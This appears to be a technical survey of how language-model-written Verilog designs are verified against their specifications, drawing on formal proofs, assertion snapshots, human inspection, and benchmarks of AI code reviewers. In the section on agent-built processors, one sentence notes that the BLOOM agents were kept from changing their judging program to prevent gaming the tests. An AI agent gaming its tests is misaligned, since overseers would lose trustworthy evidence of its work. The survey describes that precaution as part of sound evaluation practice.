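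On the problems without benchmark defects, the method's pass rate was close to that of a single model call without any proof. With either model, the method passed the golden testbench on 149 of 152 VerilogEval problems and 14 of 16 ChipBench problems. On the 42 RTLLM problems, it passed 39 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 38 with Gemini 4 Argon. The proofs do make some failures easier to interpret. If a design satisfies its contract but fails a sound testbench, either the contract misstates the specification or the translation to RTL introduced an error. A program does this translation by fixed rules after the Dafny proof, so that program must be trusted too.

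The contracts also helped find unclear specifications. In a separate experiment, the researchers had the model list the behaviours each contract left open and generate five different designs. On all eight problems they had classed as ambiguous, at least two of the five designs behaved differently.

The method can't handle latches, which caused two of the failures, and engineers have to split a design with several clocks into single-clock modules. A larger limit is that a person still has to confirm that the contract captures the requirements.

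Liu, Zhou and Jiang (2026), in *VERI-SURE*, measured how often contracts contain errors. Their contracts are looser, structured text files that give the ports, the clock and reset behaviour, the delay of each output and a summary of the function. GPT-5.2 wrote one for each of 209 problems, and the researchers compared them by hand with the specifications and found errors in 12 (5.7%). Ten errors contradicted the specification and three added requirements it didn't contain. The ports were always right. The error rate may be higher in ordinary use, because the model had access to the golden testbench while writing the contracts.

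Veri-Sure derives assertions and equivalence checks from these contracts, but uses the results only as hints for repairing the code. It bases the final decision on the golden testbench. With the hints, the system solved 57 of 67 hard problems, compared with 49 without them. But the equivalence tool stopped without a result in 4 of 30 runs, and in one case the assertions reported nothing although the simulation had found mismatches.

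Nine of the 12 problems with faulty contracts still ended in a pass, because the repair loop corrected designs to match the testbench instead of the contract. With the refinement method, the same contract errors would have produced designs proved correct against the wrong requirement. But Veri-Sure inherits any error in the golden testbench, a problem the refinement method avoids when it works from the original prompts. A reviewer can use both methods and, if a proved design fails a test, compare the contract, the test and the clause.

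### Proving that a change preserved old behaviour

Many changes to RTL are meant to tidy or extend a working design. Homs and colleagues built SVApshot for these changes. It records what the existing code does as a set of proved assertions. A language model reads the RTL and writes assertions, and a formal tool tries to prove them. The model gets up to five attempts to rewrite each assertion that fails. The system computes coverage from the proved assertions, and engineers rerun the set after every change.

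The assertions caught a real mistake that Claude 4 Sonnet made when it reorganised a block that chooses between two sources of memory requests. When the block was idle and only one source had a request, the original connected that source to the output immediately. The new version did so in a later state, so an assertion that had held for the original failed. The assertions also caught a deliberate fault that put a 64-bit multiplication one cycle off in the scoreboard.

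A snapshot took about an hour and cost around €0.50 in model fees. Coverage varied widely across the 14 modules. With GPT-4.1 mini, the assertions covered 100% of an arithmetic unit but only 42% of a branch unit and 39% of an address-translation buffer. Newer models would probably cover more, but any change in an uncovered part can go unnoticed. If a change is meant to preserve all behaviour at the ports, an equivalence check against the old version is stronger. But a failed assertion points to a specific rule, and many assertions still apply after an intended change to one part of the design.

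SVApshot treats the existing RTL as correct, so it preserves any violation already there. Applied to `div16`, it could prove and record this rule:

```verilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) valid |=> !valid);
```

The assertion requires `valid` to fall after one cycle, which is how `div16` breaks C3. If an engineer later fixed the handshake, this assertion would fail and the fix would look like a new bug. Before using a snapshot, a reviewer should compare its assertions with the specification's clauses and delete any that contradict them. A failure after a change shows only that behaviour changed, so the reviewer still has to check the specification to see whether it should have.

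### From the specification's words to a formal rule

No tool in this section proves that an assertion or contract means the same as the English clause behind it. Zheng and colleagues arrange the evidence for a generated assertion in increasing strength, from valid syntax to alignment with the specification. The one-cycle rule above gets surprisingly far:

| Evidence | How a reviewer gets it | Result for the one-cycle rule on `div16` |
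| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid syntax | Compile the assertion | Compiles |
| Formal consistency | Prove it on the RTL | Holds for every input sequence |
| Coverage | Find the logic it depends on | Involves `valid`, the step counter and `start` |
| Fault detection | Run it on mutants | Catches a mutant with `valid` stuck at 1 |
| Alignment with the specification | Compare it with the clause | Contradicts C3 |

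The rule isn't vacuous either, since `div16` does raise `valid`. Every row above the last compares the assertion with the code or with altered copies of it. Formal consistency is good evidence that the assertion is right if the RTL is a trusted reference, but when the RTL is itself under review, a proof may only mean that the code and the assertion share a mistake.

Li and colleagues translate formal rules back into English, which can reveal a missing condition. Zheng and colleagues warn that comparing such a translation with the original text measures whether the wording agrees, so an assertion with the wrong timing can pass. For example, "The circuit presents the result to the receiver" would fairly summarize both the one-cycle rule and C3.

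Examples of signals over time are harder to misread. For each assertion, a reviewer can have the tool produce a short sequence that satisfies it and one that violates it, then compare both with the clause. Under the one-cycle rule, the tool would accept a sequence in which `valid` returns to 0 before a slow receiver has taken the result, and anyone who had just read C3 should object.

Two people can also write the same clause as an assertion separately, then test whether each version implies the other, using the kind of check that Fu and colleagues used. Where the versions differ, the tool produces a counterexample, and the specification's author can decide what the circuit should do in that case. The check won't catch a misreading that both people share, so at least one of them should know how the rest of the system uses the circuit.

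## Reading the code against the specification: human and model reviewers

A reviewer can also check a clause of the specification by reading the RTL, without running the code or writing a formal rule. The reviewer finds the signals the clause concerns, traces what sets them, and explains whether the code meets the clause.

Take the divider's clause C3 again, which requires the circuit to hold its result until the receiver accepts it. Outside reset, a single line of `div16` sets `valid`:

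```verilog
valid <= (n == 1);
```

The step counter `n` equals 1 for one cycle per division, so `valid` is also 1 for one cycle. No line reads `ready`, so the receiver can't keep `valid` at 1 for longer, and the design violates C3. The other two faults are even easier to spot. The code ties `error` to 0, which breaks C2, and the words `or posedge rst` break C4. Someone with the list of clauses could find all three in a few minutes, although the random tests almost always miss them.

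C1, which requires correct quotients and remainders, is much harder to review this way. The reviewer would have to follow 16 rounds of shifting and subtraction for arbitrary numbers, and it's easy to miss a slightly wrong comparison. A proof or a large set of random tests suits that clause better.

### What engineers find by reading

Michael Fagan developed formal code inspection at IBM and published the method in 1976. According to O'Reilly's *Formal Inspections*, it differs from an ordinary review in several ways. For example, checklists direct reviewers to areas that caused trouble before, and reviewers look for defects without trying to correct them.

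Gilray (1996), in *Applying the Code Inspection Process to Hardware Descriptions*, describes a year of such inspections on Verilog at a Hewlett-Packard chip division. The engineers defined a defect as any deviation from the module's specification. Teams of up to seven inspected 100 to 700 statements at a time. Each person attended an overview of up to 90 minutes, read the code alone for two to four hours, and then met with the team for two to three hours while one engineer explained the code block by block. A full team could therefore spend 40 to 60 working hours on one module.

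The teams found relatively few major defects, which Gilray thought was probably because the authors had already simulated and synthesised the code. About 35% of the topics discussed concerned coding style, and another 30% concerned what the synthesis tool would build. None of his categories covers whether the code did what its specification required. Gilray valued these discussions because they spread good practice, but the mix of topics suggests that an open-ended review drifts towards style and tools. One way to prevent this is to give the reviewer one clause of the specification at a time.

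Intel's engineers got much more out of reading code. Bentley (2001), in *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor*, counted the logic bugs they found before the first chips were made:

| How the engineers found the bug | Bugs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | 5,809 | 74% |
| Reading the code | 1,554 | 20% |
| Formal verification and other checks | 492 | 6% |

Bentley doesn't give the hours spent reading, or estimate how many of the 1,554 bugs would have turned up later in simulation. The counts are also a poor measure of each method's value. Formal verification found just over 100 bugs, but Bentley believed that about 20 of them would have escaped every other check before manufacture. One was a multiplication error that random operands would trigger about once in 5 × 10²⁰ tries.

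Comparing code with its specification might help with two of the causes of bugs he lists. Miscommunication, such as architects not making their expectations clear to designers, caused 11.4% of the bugs that Intel analysed. Another 2.6% came from designers misunderstanding the task, usually because they had not read the whole specification or had started before it was complete. Tests written by the same designer would probably repeat the misunderstanding.

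Hewlett-Packard's low yield may be the better guide for model-written RTL, since that code has usually passed simulation before a reviewer sees it. But with the easy bugs gone, each remaining bug matters more, and safety rules require review as well as testing. In *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), the FAA asks developers of the two most critical classes of aircraft electronics to review the design and trace it to its requirements. The FAA also warns that code coverage doesn't show whether the tests for those requirements are complete.

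Other review rules are looser. OpenSecura's *Signoff Checklist*, a copy of the one for the OpenTitan security chip, requires "a simple design review" by an independent designer, and OpenTitan's *Ascon Checklist* for a newer block has the same item. An engineer could tick it without comparing the code with the documentation clause by clause. Tseng, Takara and Ayari, in *Accelerating and Improving FPGA Design Reviews Using Analysis Tools*, criticise review checklists for often recording whether somebody did a task but not how, and for covering the problems of past projects. They worked for Mentor, which sells the analysis tools they recommend instead. Still, a linter finds combinational loops and incomplete state machines faster than a person can. It doesn't check the code against the specification, so reviewers should spend their time on that comparison.

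Human review is limited mainly by time. On an engineers' forum, alb (2014) estimated that reviewing about 100,000 lines at 150 lines an hour would take about 85 working days. A language model can read the same code in minutes, so it matters a lot whether its verdicts are reliable.

### Twelve model reviewers

*RTLReviewBench*, from November 2026, has the most direct measurements. It contains 114 pairs of Verilog modules. Each pair shares a specification, but only one of its modules passes the official testbench. In 97 pairs, the faulty module is a real mistake that a Qwen2.5-Coder model made on a VerilogEval problem. In the other 17, taken from ChipBench, engineers planted the fault. The main set excludes six pairs whose failures came from the simulator rather than the logic.

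A reviewer gets the whole specification and one of the two modules, with no simulator or other tools. It answers "correct", "buggy" or "abstain" and gives its confidence and a short reason. Because the reviewer gets the whole specification at once, the experiment doesn't test whether checking one clause at a time would work better.

| Reviewer | Bugs missed | Correct modules rejected | Both modules in a pair judged correctly |
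| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, with extended thinking | 2.6% | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 93.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 86.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% | 84.2% |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 15.8% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 57.9% |
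| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% |

Eleven of the 12 reviewers missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, while false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%. In total, the reviewers rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Llama accounted for 30 of the misses.

A low miss rate means little by itself, because a reviewer that rejected everything would miss no bugs. GPT-4.1 comes fairly close to rejecting everything. Only the top three reviewers look good in both columns.

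The reviewers also gave little sign of when they were unsure. The scores imply that none of them abstained in any of the main experiment's 2,736 reviews. Gemma reported full confidence on 224 of the 228 modules and got 48 wrong. Models that reasoned at length before answering gave more accurate confidence scores.

### Why models reject correct code

*RTLReviewBench* identifies three recurring causes. The first is misapplied Verilog rules. For example, one multiplier shifts a 4-bit number left and assigns the result to an 8-bit wire. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected the code with 98% confidence, on the grounds that the shift would lose every bit beyond the fourth. But Verilog widens the calculation to match the destination, so no bits are lost.

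Reviewers also invent requirements, rejecting a module for its latency, reset style or coding conventions when the specification doesn't mention them. Third, they apply the rules of an older dialect and call a construct illegal although SystemVerilog allows it.

GPT-4.1 mini rejected 61 correct modules. It made errors about bit widths, state encodings, tables or port ranges in 27 cases, about latency, resets or waveforms in 22, and about dialect, latches or unknown values in nine. In the other three, its explanation contradicted its verdict.

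One of the modules labelled correct is probably wrong. All 12 reviewers rejected the reference design for VerilogEval problem 93, because the specification's Karnaugh map has a 1 in a cell where the design outputs 0. The design passes its testbench, so the 12 rejections count as false. Li and colleagues had independently classed the same problem as contradictory. If the reviewers were right, Claude Haiku 5.5 without extended thinking wrongly rejected only one module in the set.

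### Asking for the reason before the verdict

The benchmark's standard prompt asks for the verdict before the reason. In 15 cases this led to a verdict that the reason contradicted. Gemma, for example, marked a faulty module as correct, then wrote, "This is XOR. The spec asks for XNOR. The implementation is buggy."

A second version of the prompt reverses the order and tells the model to trace the signals, operators and timing step by step before deciding. All 15 contradictions disappeared, and the weaker models rejected far fewer correct modules:

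| Reviewer | Correct modules rejected, verdict first | Correct modules rejected, reason first | Bugs missed, verdict first | Bugs missed, reason first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 19.3% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% | 18.4% | 2.6% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 15.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 19.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
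| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

Despite the improvement, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each missed about five times as many bugs as before, perhaps because they had earlier caught some bugs only by rejecting nearly everything. The changes in the last two rows are only one or two modules and could be due to chance.

A further experiment tested the two changes separately and together on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma. Moving the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 8 points. Asking for a step-by-step trace after the verdict lowered accuracy by 1 point, even though it made the answers about three times as long. Making both changes raised accuracy by 13 points. A model rarely changes a verdict it has already written, so the trace has to come before the verdict.

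This helps to explain an apparently opposite result from software. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program, and asked whether each program met its description. The more they asked for, the more often GPT-4o rejected correct Python programs from two standard collections:

| What the prompt asks for | HumanEval, correct programs rejected | MBPP, correct programs rejected |
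| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict only | 26.2% | 35.9% |
| Verdict, then explanation | 58.5% | 74.1% |
| Verdict, then explanation and fix | 73.2% | 87.9% |

All three prompts ask for the verdict first, so the explanation could only justify a decision the model had already made. That explains why the verdicts didn't improve, but not why false rejections rose so steeply. Asking for a fix may suggest that the code needs one, and *RTLReviewBench* avoids this by telling reviewers not to repair the code. The effect also varies by model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's false rejections on HumanEval rose only from 26.2% to 36.0%, and those of a small Mistral model fell when it had to explain its verdicts.

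Jin and Chen suggest that the reviewer should have to cite the exact requirement and give an input that breaks it. Combined with the ordering result, this gives a form in which the verdict is the last field. For C3 and `div16`, a good answer would look like this:

```json
{
  "clause": "C3: hold the result until the receiver accepts it",
  "trace": "valid is 1 only in the cycle after n == 1. No line reads ready.",
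  "counterexample": "Keep ready at 0. valid is 1 at edge 17 and 0 at edge 18.",
  "verdict": "violates"
}
```

The prompt should also include the agreed reading of the clause and any assumptions the specification lets the design make about its surroundings. If the prompt omits the rule that a new division starts only after the receiver has taken the last result, a reviewer could reject a compliant divider for losing that result. It is better to leave out comments and file names, as in *RTLReviewBench*, because a comment such as "holds result until accepted" describes what the author intended, which the code may not do.

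Sampling the same model several times didn't help. When *RTLReviewBench* took the majority of five answers from each of three models, accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. All five answers agreed on 93–94% of the modules, including many where they were wrong.

Combining the verdicts of different models helped a little. A majority vote of Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-120b judged 98.2% of the modules correctly, compared with 97.4% for Haiku alone, but this was the best trio in hindsight. Looking at where two good reviewers disagree may be more useful. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 modules and were wrong on two of those. An engineer or a simulation could then settle the other nine.

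### How many flags are right

*RTLReviewBench* has one faulty module for every correct one, whereas a reviewer in practice may see mostly correct designs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 designs violate their specification:

| | GPT-5.4's rates | Claude Haiku 5.5's rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violating designs flagged, out of 100 | 97 | 97 |
| Compliant designs flagged, out of 900 | 260 | 16 |
| Total flags | 357 | 113 |
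| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 86% |

The two reviewers miss the same share of bugs, but nearly three in four of GPT-5.4's flags would be wrong. If an engineer needs half an hour to check each flag, checking them all would take about 180 hours, including 130 spent on compliant designs. *Processor Verification with hwBugHunt* (2008) says that a bug-finding tool with many false positives is probably useless, because engineers stop looking at its warnings. Having GPT-5.4 state its reason before its verdict would raise the share of its flags that are correct from 27% to about 36%.

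In general, if *p* is the share of designs that comply, *m* the share of violations that the reviewer misses, and *f* the share of compliant designs that it rejects, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{(1-p)(1-m)}{(1-p)(1-m)+p\,f}$$

The result depends heavily on *p*, which testing raises by removing many faulty designs before review. If only 3% of the designs that reach the reviewer violate their specification, 62% of Haiku's flags would be right, compared with 9% of GPT-5.4's.

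Haiku's figure is also uncertain, because it rests on two rejected modules out of 114. The 95% interval for its false-rejection rate runs from 0.2% to 6.2%. If 100 of 1,000 designs violate the specification, that interval means between 63% and 98% of its flags would be right. A team that wants to rely on a reviewer should measure both rates on its own designs.

Acceptances look much more reliable in this calculation. GPT-5.4 would accept about 643 of the 1,000 designs, and only three or four of those would violate their specification. The model would then be a useful second opinion on a design that has passed its tests, if its miss rate is the same for such designs.

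### Violations that the tests miss

There is no good evidence that the rates at which reviewers catch faults in *RTLReviewBench* also hold for violations that tests miss, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to find. Every faulty module in the study fails a testbench. Reviewers could do better or worse on violations that pass. A missing handshake is obvious to someone who looks for `ready` in the code, while a wrong result in one rare arithmetic case is hard to find by either reading or testing.

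VerilogEval problem 93 is the only clear case in the set of a design that passes its tests but contradicts its specification, and every reviewer rejected it. This is only mildly encouraging, because several of these reviewers reject about half of all designs. Another module, like `div16`, uses an asynchronous reset even though its specification requires all registers to change on the clock edge. This was the only bug that Gemini 3.1 Pro missed. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected the module, but they objected to a legal SystemVerilog construct and never mentioned the reset.

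How often reviewers miss a bug also depends on its kind. For 42 of the designs, *RTLReviewBench* has both a real mistake by a language model and a synthetic mutant with one operator or value changed. The 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 synthetic ones, while their false-rejection rate hardly changed. The difference remains without Llama, the weakest reviewer, with 19 real and 5 synthetic bugs missed out of 462 each. A model's own mistake usually comes with surrounding code that fits it, so it stands out less than a swapped operator in otherwise sensible code. Mutants are useful for testing a testbench, but a team that tests its reviewers with them will probably overestimate how well the reviewers catch real bugs.

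The real mistakes come from Qwen2.5-Coder models, which are weak by current standards, and a stronger model's errors may be harder to see. The modules are also short, from 6 to 134 lines with an average of 29, so a reviewer can read the whole design at once. Reviewers made the most false rejections on longer modules with several blocks. Most of the reference designs are public, so a reviewer may recognise a correct module from its training without checking it. The reviewers did better on the VerilogEval problems than on the newer ChipBench ones, which fits this explanation, though the ChipBench modules are also longer.

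### Checking a flag

A reviewer can correctly call a module buggy for the wrong reason, as with the asynchronous reset. *RTLReviewBench* therefore checked the explanations for all 1,309 bugs that the reviewers detected. Two models classified each explanation, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation that the models had labelled false. In 94% of the detections, the reviewer had named the real defect. Llama did much worse, flagging 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explaining only 41%. The two judging models tended to rate explanations from their own model families more favourably, so the percentages are slightly uncertain.

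These figures cover only faulty modules. When a model reports a fault in a correct module, its explanation must be wrong somewhere. Jin and Chen classified what the models claimed in 4,190 such cases. In 48.2% of them, the models claimed a logic error, often with no input that would show it. They added requirements in 14.1%, claimed a boundary error in 13.2%, and misread the description in 11.7%.

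Most such claims are quick to check. If the reviewer can't cite a clause in the specification, it probably invented the requirement. An engineer can compile the code to see whether a construct is legal, or run a short simulation to see whether a shift loses bits. If the reviewer gives a counterexample, the engineer can confirm that the specification allows those inputs and requires the output the reviewer expected, then run it as a new test.

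Jin and Chen automated part of this with a filter for cases where a model rejects a program and proposes a fix. The filter runs the original and fixed versions on the existing tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the description. It overturns the rejection if both versions pass and behave alike, or if only the original passes. Averaged over the five models, false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, but the number of faulty programs accepted rose slightly.

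This filter is risky for designs that have already passed their tests. Suppose a reviewer correctly rejects `div16` for breaking C3 and proposes a version that waits for `ready`. If the extra tests also keep `ready` at 1, the two versions behave alike in those tests and the filter overturns a correct rejection. An equivalence checker would return an input sequence with a slow receiver, where the two versions differ, and an engineer could compare both outputs with C3. If the checker proved the two versions equal, the reviewer's fix would not change the outputs and the engineer could set that complaint aside, although the design might still violate the clause in a way that neither version addresses.

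## Putting the steps together in a review procedure

Tests, proofs and reading each catch violations that the others miss, so a reviewer needs all of them, in an order that doesn't waste work. Researchers have published several procedures for checking model-written RTL, but few of their stages compare the design with its written specification.

### What published procedures can reject

Chakravertty, Koshti and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows*, recommend four steps: specify, constrain, validate and repair. An engineer lists the module's name, ports, clock and reset style, then puts this interface into the prompt with strict language rules. A linter, a testbench and a synthesis tool check the generated code. If any check fails, the model gets a short error message and tries again, up to five times.

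Susan, Shivaranjani and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE-RTL*, use five stages and then build the surviving designs for an FPGA and a 65-nanometre chip process.

| Procedure | Stage | What it can reject | What it compares the design with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four steps | Specify | Nothing, since no design exists yet | – |
| Four steps | Constrain | Nothing; a script corrects names, ports and dialect | Port list, language rules |
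| Four steps | Validate | Illegal code, failed tests, code that won't synthesise | Language rules, testbench, synthesis tool |
| Four steps | Repair | Designs that still fail after the last attempt | Testbench and, for harder tasks, a reference design |
| GRADE-RTL | Port signature | A wrong interface | Required ports |
| GRADE-RTL | Compilation | Illegal Verilog | Language rules |
| GRADE-RTL | Elaboration | Missing submodules, mismatched parameters | The rest of the code |
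| GRADE-RTL | Completeness | Placeholders, outputs that nothing drives | The design itself |
| GRADE-RTL | Equivalence | Different behaviour | Reference design |
| GRADE-RTL | Implementation | Nothing; it measures area, timing and power | Reference design |

The prompts and port lists come from the written specification, but the code's behaviour is then checked against a testbench or a reference design. Chakravertty and colleagues acknowledge that their testbenches define correctness, and that incomplete tests may have inflated their pass rates.

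Their results also show that neither synthesis nor simulation can replace the other. Of 450 designs from three small models, 67% synthesised but only 52% passed simulation, so at least 67 designs became valid circuits with the wrong function. Traffic-light controllers failed synthesis because the models left out the default branch of a `case` statement, but they passed simulation because no test put the controller in an unlisted state.

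GRADE-RTL covers ten open-source designs, including ciphers, multipliers and a serial port. Each of nine models had three attempts per design, with a hint about the earliest failure. This table counts where the best attempt stopped:

| | Ports | Compilation | Elaboration | Completeness | Equivalence | Passed all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five models specialised in RTL | 27 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
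| Four general models | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 14 |

Claude accounts for seven of the 17 full passes, DeepSeek for three, and GPT-5 and Gemini for two each. These are older models, and current ones would probably do better. Of the 21 designs that reached the equivalence check, only four failed it. The check may have caught more errors than that, because a model could have failed it on one attempt and used the hint to repair the design on the next. Some of the four failures may not be real differences, since Susan and colleagues count a timeout or a tool error as a failure.

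### Requirements that functional simulation doesn't check

**Interface and synthesis.** A design can calculate correctly and still have an interface that doesn't match what it connects to. In *From Natural Language to Silicon* (2026), models wrote some designs in C, and a tool converted them to Verilog. The converted modules used start and done signals that the standard testbenches didn't expect, so they failed whether or not the calculation was right.

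In the same experiments, between 83% and 100% of the designs that passed simulation also synthesised for one family of FPGAs, depending on the language the model wrote in. The few designs converted from C that passed simulation all synthesised for that family, but only 47% did for another. Whether a design synthesises therefore depends on the tool and the target, and the reviewer should name both.

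In *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (2026), Fu, Karri and colleagues collected 32,320 designs from 32 models and found 195 that a simulator could parse but a synthesis tool rejected. The most common causes were malformed blocks, missing modules and constructs with no circuit equivalent, such as `while` loops. Reference designs need this check too. *TuRTLe* (2025) reports that six references in VerilogEval and six in RTLLM failed a functional or synthesis check. RTLLM's arithmetic unit, for example, has three pins that nothing drives.

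**Area and timing.** Two equivalent designs can differ greatly in area and power. In GRADE-RTL, Claude's version of a motor-style feedback controller matched the reference's behaviour but used 5.7 times the area and three times the power. RTLCoder, a much smaller model, produced an equivalent version that used 10% less area than the reference. Claude's multiplier was also correct, but its slowest path left only 0.41 nanoseconds to spare in a 10-nanosecond clock cycle.

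Fu, Karri and colleagues turn such differences into a score, using area *a*, delay *d* and number of synthesis warnings *w*, with stars for the reference design:

$$\text{cost} = 0.5\,\frac{a}{a^*} + 0.5\,\frac{d}{d^*} + 0.1\max(0,\,w-w^*), \qquad \text{score} = \min\!\left(\frac{100}{\text{cost}},\,100\right)$$

A design with twice the reference's area, the same delay and no extra warnings has a cost of 1.5 and scores 67. This score is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't determine whether a design meets its specification. A design's area violates the specification only if it exceeds a specified limit, so without one, even the oversized controller's area isn't a violation.

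**Simulation that differs from the circuit.** A synthesis tool can also build something other than what the simulator ran. Accellera's *Functional Mismatches* (2002), a proposal for the Verilog synthesis standard, describes a decoder like this one, which should set one of four outputs when `en` is 1 and none when it is 0:

```verilog
always @* begin
  y = 4'b0000;
  (* synthesis, full_case *)
  case ({en, a})
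    3'b100: y[0] = 1;
    3'b101: y[1] = 1;
    3'b110: y[2] = 1;
    3'b111: y[3] = 1;
  endcase
end
```

The `full_case` note tells the synthesis tool that the four listed cases are the only ones that matter. In all four, `en` is 1, so the tool can remove `en` from the circuit. The simulator ignores the note:

| `en` | `a` | `y` in simulation | `y` in the circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0100 | 0100 |
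| 0 | 2 | 0000 | 0100 |

The RTL passes a test with `en` at 0, but the chip ignores its enable signal. Running the same test on the synthesised netlist exposes the fault. Initial values cause a similar mismatch, because a register declared with `reg q = 0` starts at 0 in simulation but usually not on a chip.

### Two precedents for separating compliance from passing

DO-254 is the main standard for developing aircraft electronics, and it gives each device an assurance level based on how much harm a failure could do. The FAA's circular on the standard separates several questions that a test result tends to merge. For the top two levels, A and B, someone independent should check that the requirements are correct and complete. A reviewer should also confirm that each test suits the requirement it traces to, and that the tests together cover the whole requirement. Other objectives cover the synthesis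 and layout reports, and timing across the expected range of temperature, supply voltage and manufacturing variation. EASA, the European regulator, recognises the same standard in *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020).

At levels A and B, the FAA also wants developers to write down what the design should do under abnormal conditions. The divider's specification forbids starting a new division before the receiver has taken the previous result, but it doesn't define what happens if one starts anyway, which would be a missing requirement on an aircraft.

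The other precedent comes from RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor must carry out. A company that wants to list its processor core as compatible has to run an official set of test programs and compare the results with a reference model's. Baum and Dockser, in *Architectural Compatibility Test*, state that passing "does not mean that the design complies with the RISC-V Architecture". They call the tests a minimal filter and expect developers to have verified the design thoroughly before running them.

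Their rules for failures are just as useful to a reviewer. The developer can request a waiver if the test or the reference model is faulty, including when the architecture allows several results and the reference model produces a different one than the design. Two committees must approve the waiver. It covers one test case on one version of the design, ends when somebody corrects the test, and never waives the underlying requirement. An ambiguous requirement doesn't qualify for a waiver, because Baum and Dockser want the specification clarified.

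### How researchers judged processors written by agents

In 2026, several groups had agents write or rework whole processors:

| Processor | What the agents did | How the researchers checked its behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VerCore, March | Built a small processor from a 219-word document in 12 hours | Compared it with the RISC-V simulator Spike on test programs |
| Three-wide core, October | Turned a very simple core into one that executes instructions out of order | Compared every completed instruction with a Python model, then ran the core on an FPGA board |
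| BLOOM, November | Made an existing open-source core 2.34 times as fast | Ran short unit tests and benchmark excerpts, then a full benchmark suite of over 30 trillion instructions |

In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe how an agent built the VerCore processor from a document that required an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. The agent measured this average in its testbench. Without that requirement, it sometimes built a noticeably slower processor. They conclude that requirements have to be measurable. The document also included an instruction to "aim for" a 1.6 GHz clock, and the best version reached 1.48 GHz. This is a violation if "aim for" states a requirement but not if it states a goal, and somebody should decide which it is before seeing the result.

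The October core in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) had the strictest acceptance rule. A full-length simulation and two separate board runs, all using the same frozen code, had to produce matching output, and a person approved the work. Longer runs also mattered for performance. One version was faster over ten iterations of a benchmark but took 10% more cycles over 8,000, because it entered a slow state at iteration 238 and never left it.

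Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) presented BLOOM in *From Seed to BLOOM*. The agents couldn't access or change the program that judged them, which removed one way of gaming the tests. An intermediate version completed 74% more instructions per cycle than the original, but its slowest path was 2.5 times as long, so it would have run programs about 30% slower. The final version could run at a higher clock frequency than the original in the 130-nanometre process that the agents optimised for, but in a commercial 16-nanometre process its slowest path was about 14% longer than the original's.

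All three verdicts on behaviour are based mainly on running programs. This gives strong evidence about the instructions those programs use, but RISC-V has many rules that ordinary programs rarely exercise. In *VSpector*, Jia, You and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract each rule from the official text, find the code that implements it, and judge whether the code follows the rule. They applied this method to two mature open-source processors, CVA6 and XiangShan. Of 217 reported violations, people confirmed 148, which came from 73 distinct bugs. Forty-two of the bugs were new, and a leading tool that tests processors with random programs found none of these 42 in 24 hours per processor.

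Comparing XiangShan with Spike can't reveal one of the new bugs. When a performance counter overflows, the processor must eventually set an interrupt bit. XiangShan sends the request to set this bit for only one cycle, and the request is lost if software writes to the same register in that cycle. Spike keeps these counters at zero, which the specification permits, so they never overflow. A reference model can therefore comply with a specification and still be no help in checking a design against some of its clauses.

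### An order of work

If several independent checks can each reject a design, and work stops at the first rejection, the cheapest order runs them by increasing

$$\frac{\text{cost of the check}}{\text{chance that it rejects the design}}$$

A lint run that takes one minute and rejects one design in ten takes 10 minutes per rejected design. Two hours of reading that rejects one in five takes 600 minutes per rejected design, so it should come later even though it finds more faults. Time per rejection doesn't settle the whole order, because some steps depend on others.

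The review starts with port comparison, linting, elaboration and a trial synthesis, because these take little time and need no decision about how the circuit should behave. How many faulty designs they catch varies by model. In NVIDIA's *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, 29.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's VerilogEval designs failed to parse, and about 6% had functional errors. For Claude Opus 4.6, under 3% failed to parse or broke a static rule, and over 6% had functional errors.

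Next, the reviewer lists the specification's clauses and agrees with its author on what each one means. This has to happen before anyone runs a test, so that the results can't influence the interpretation. The list should include any security requirements, since a model often omits protections that nobody asked for, as well as limits on area, clock frequency and power.

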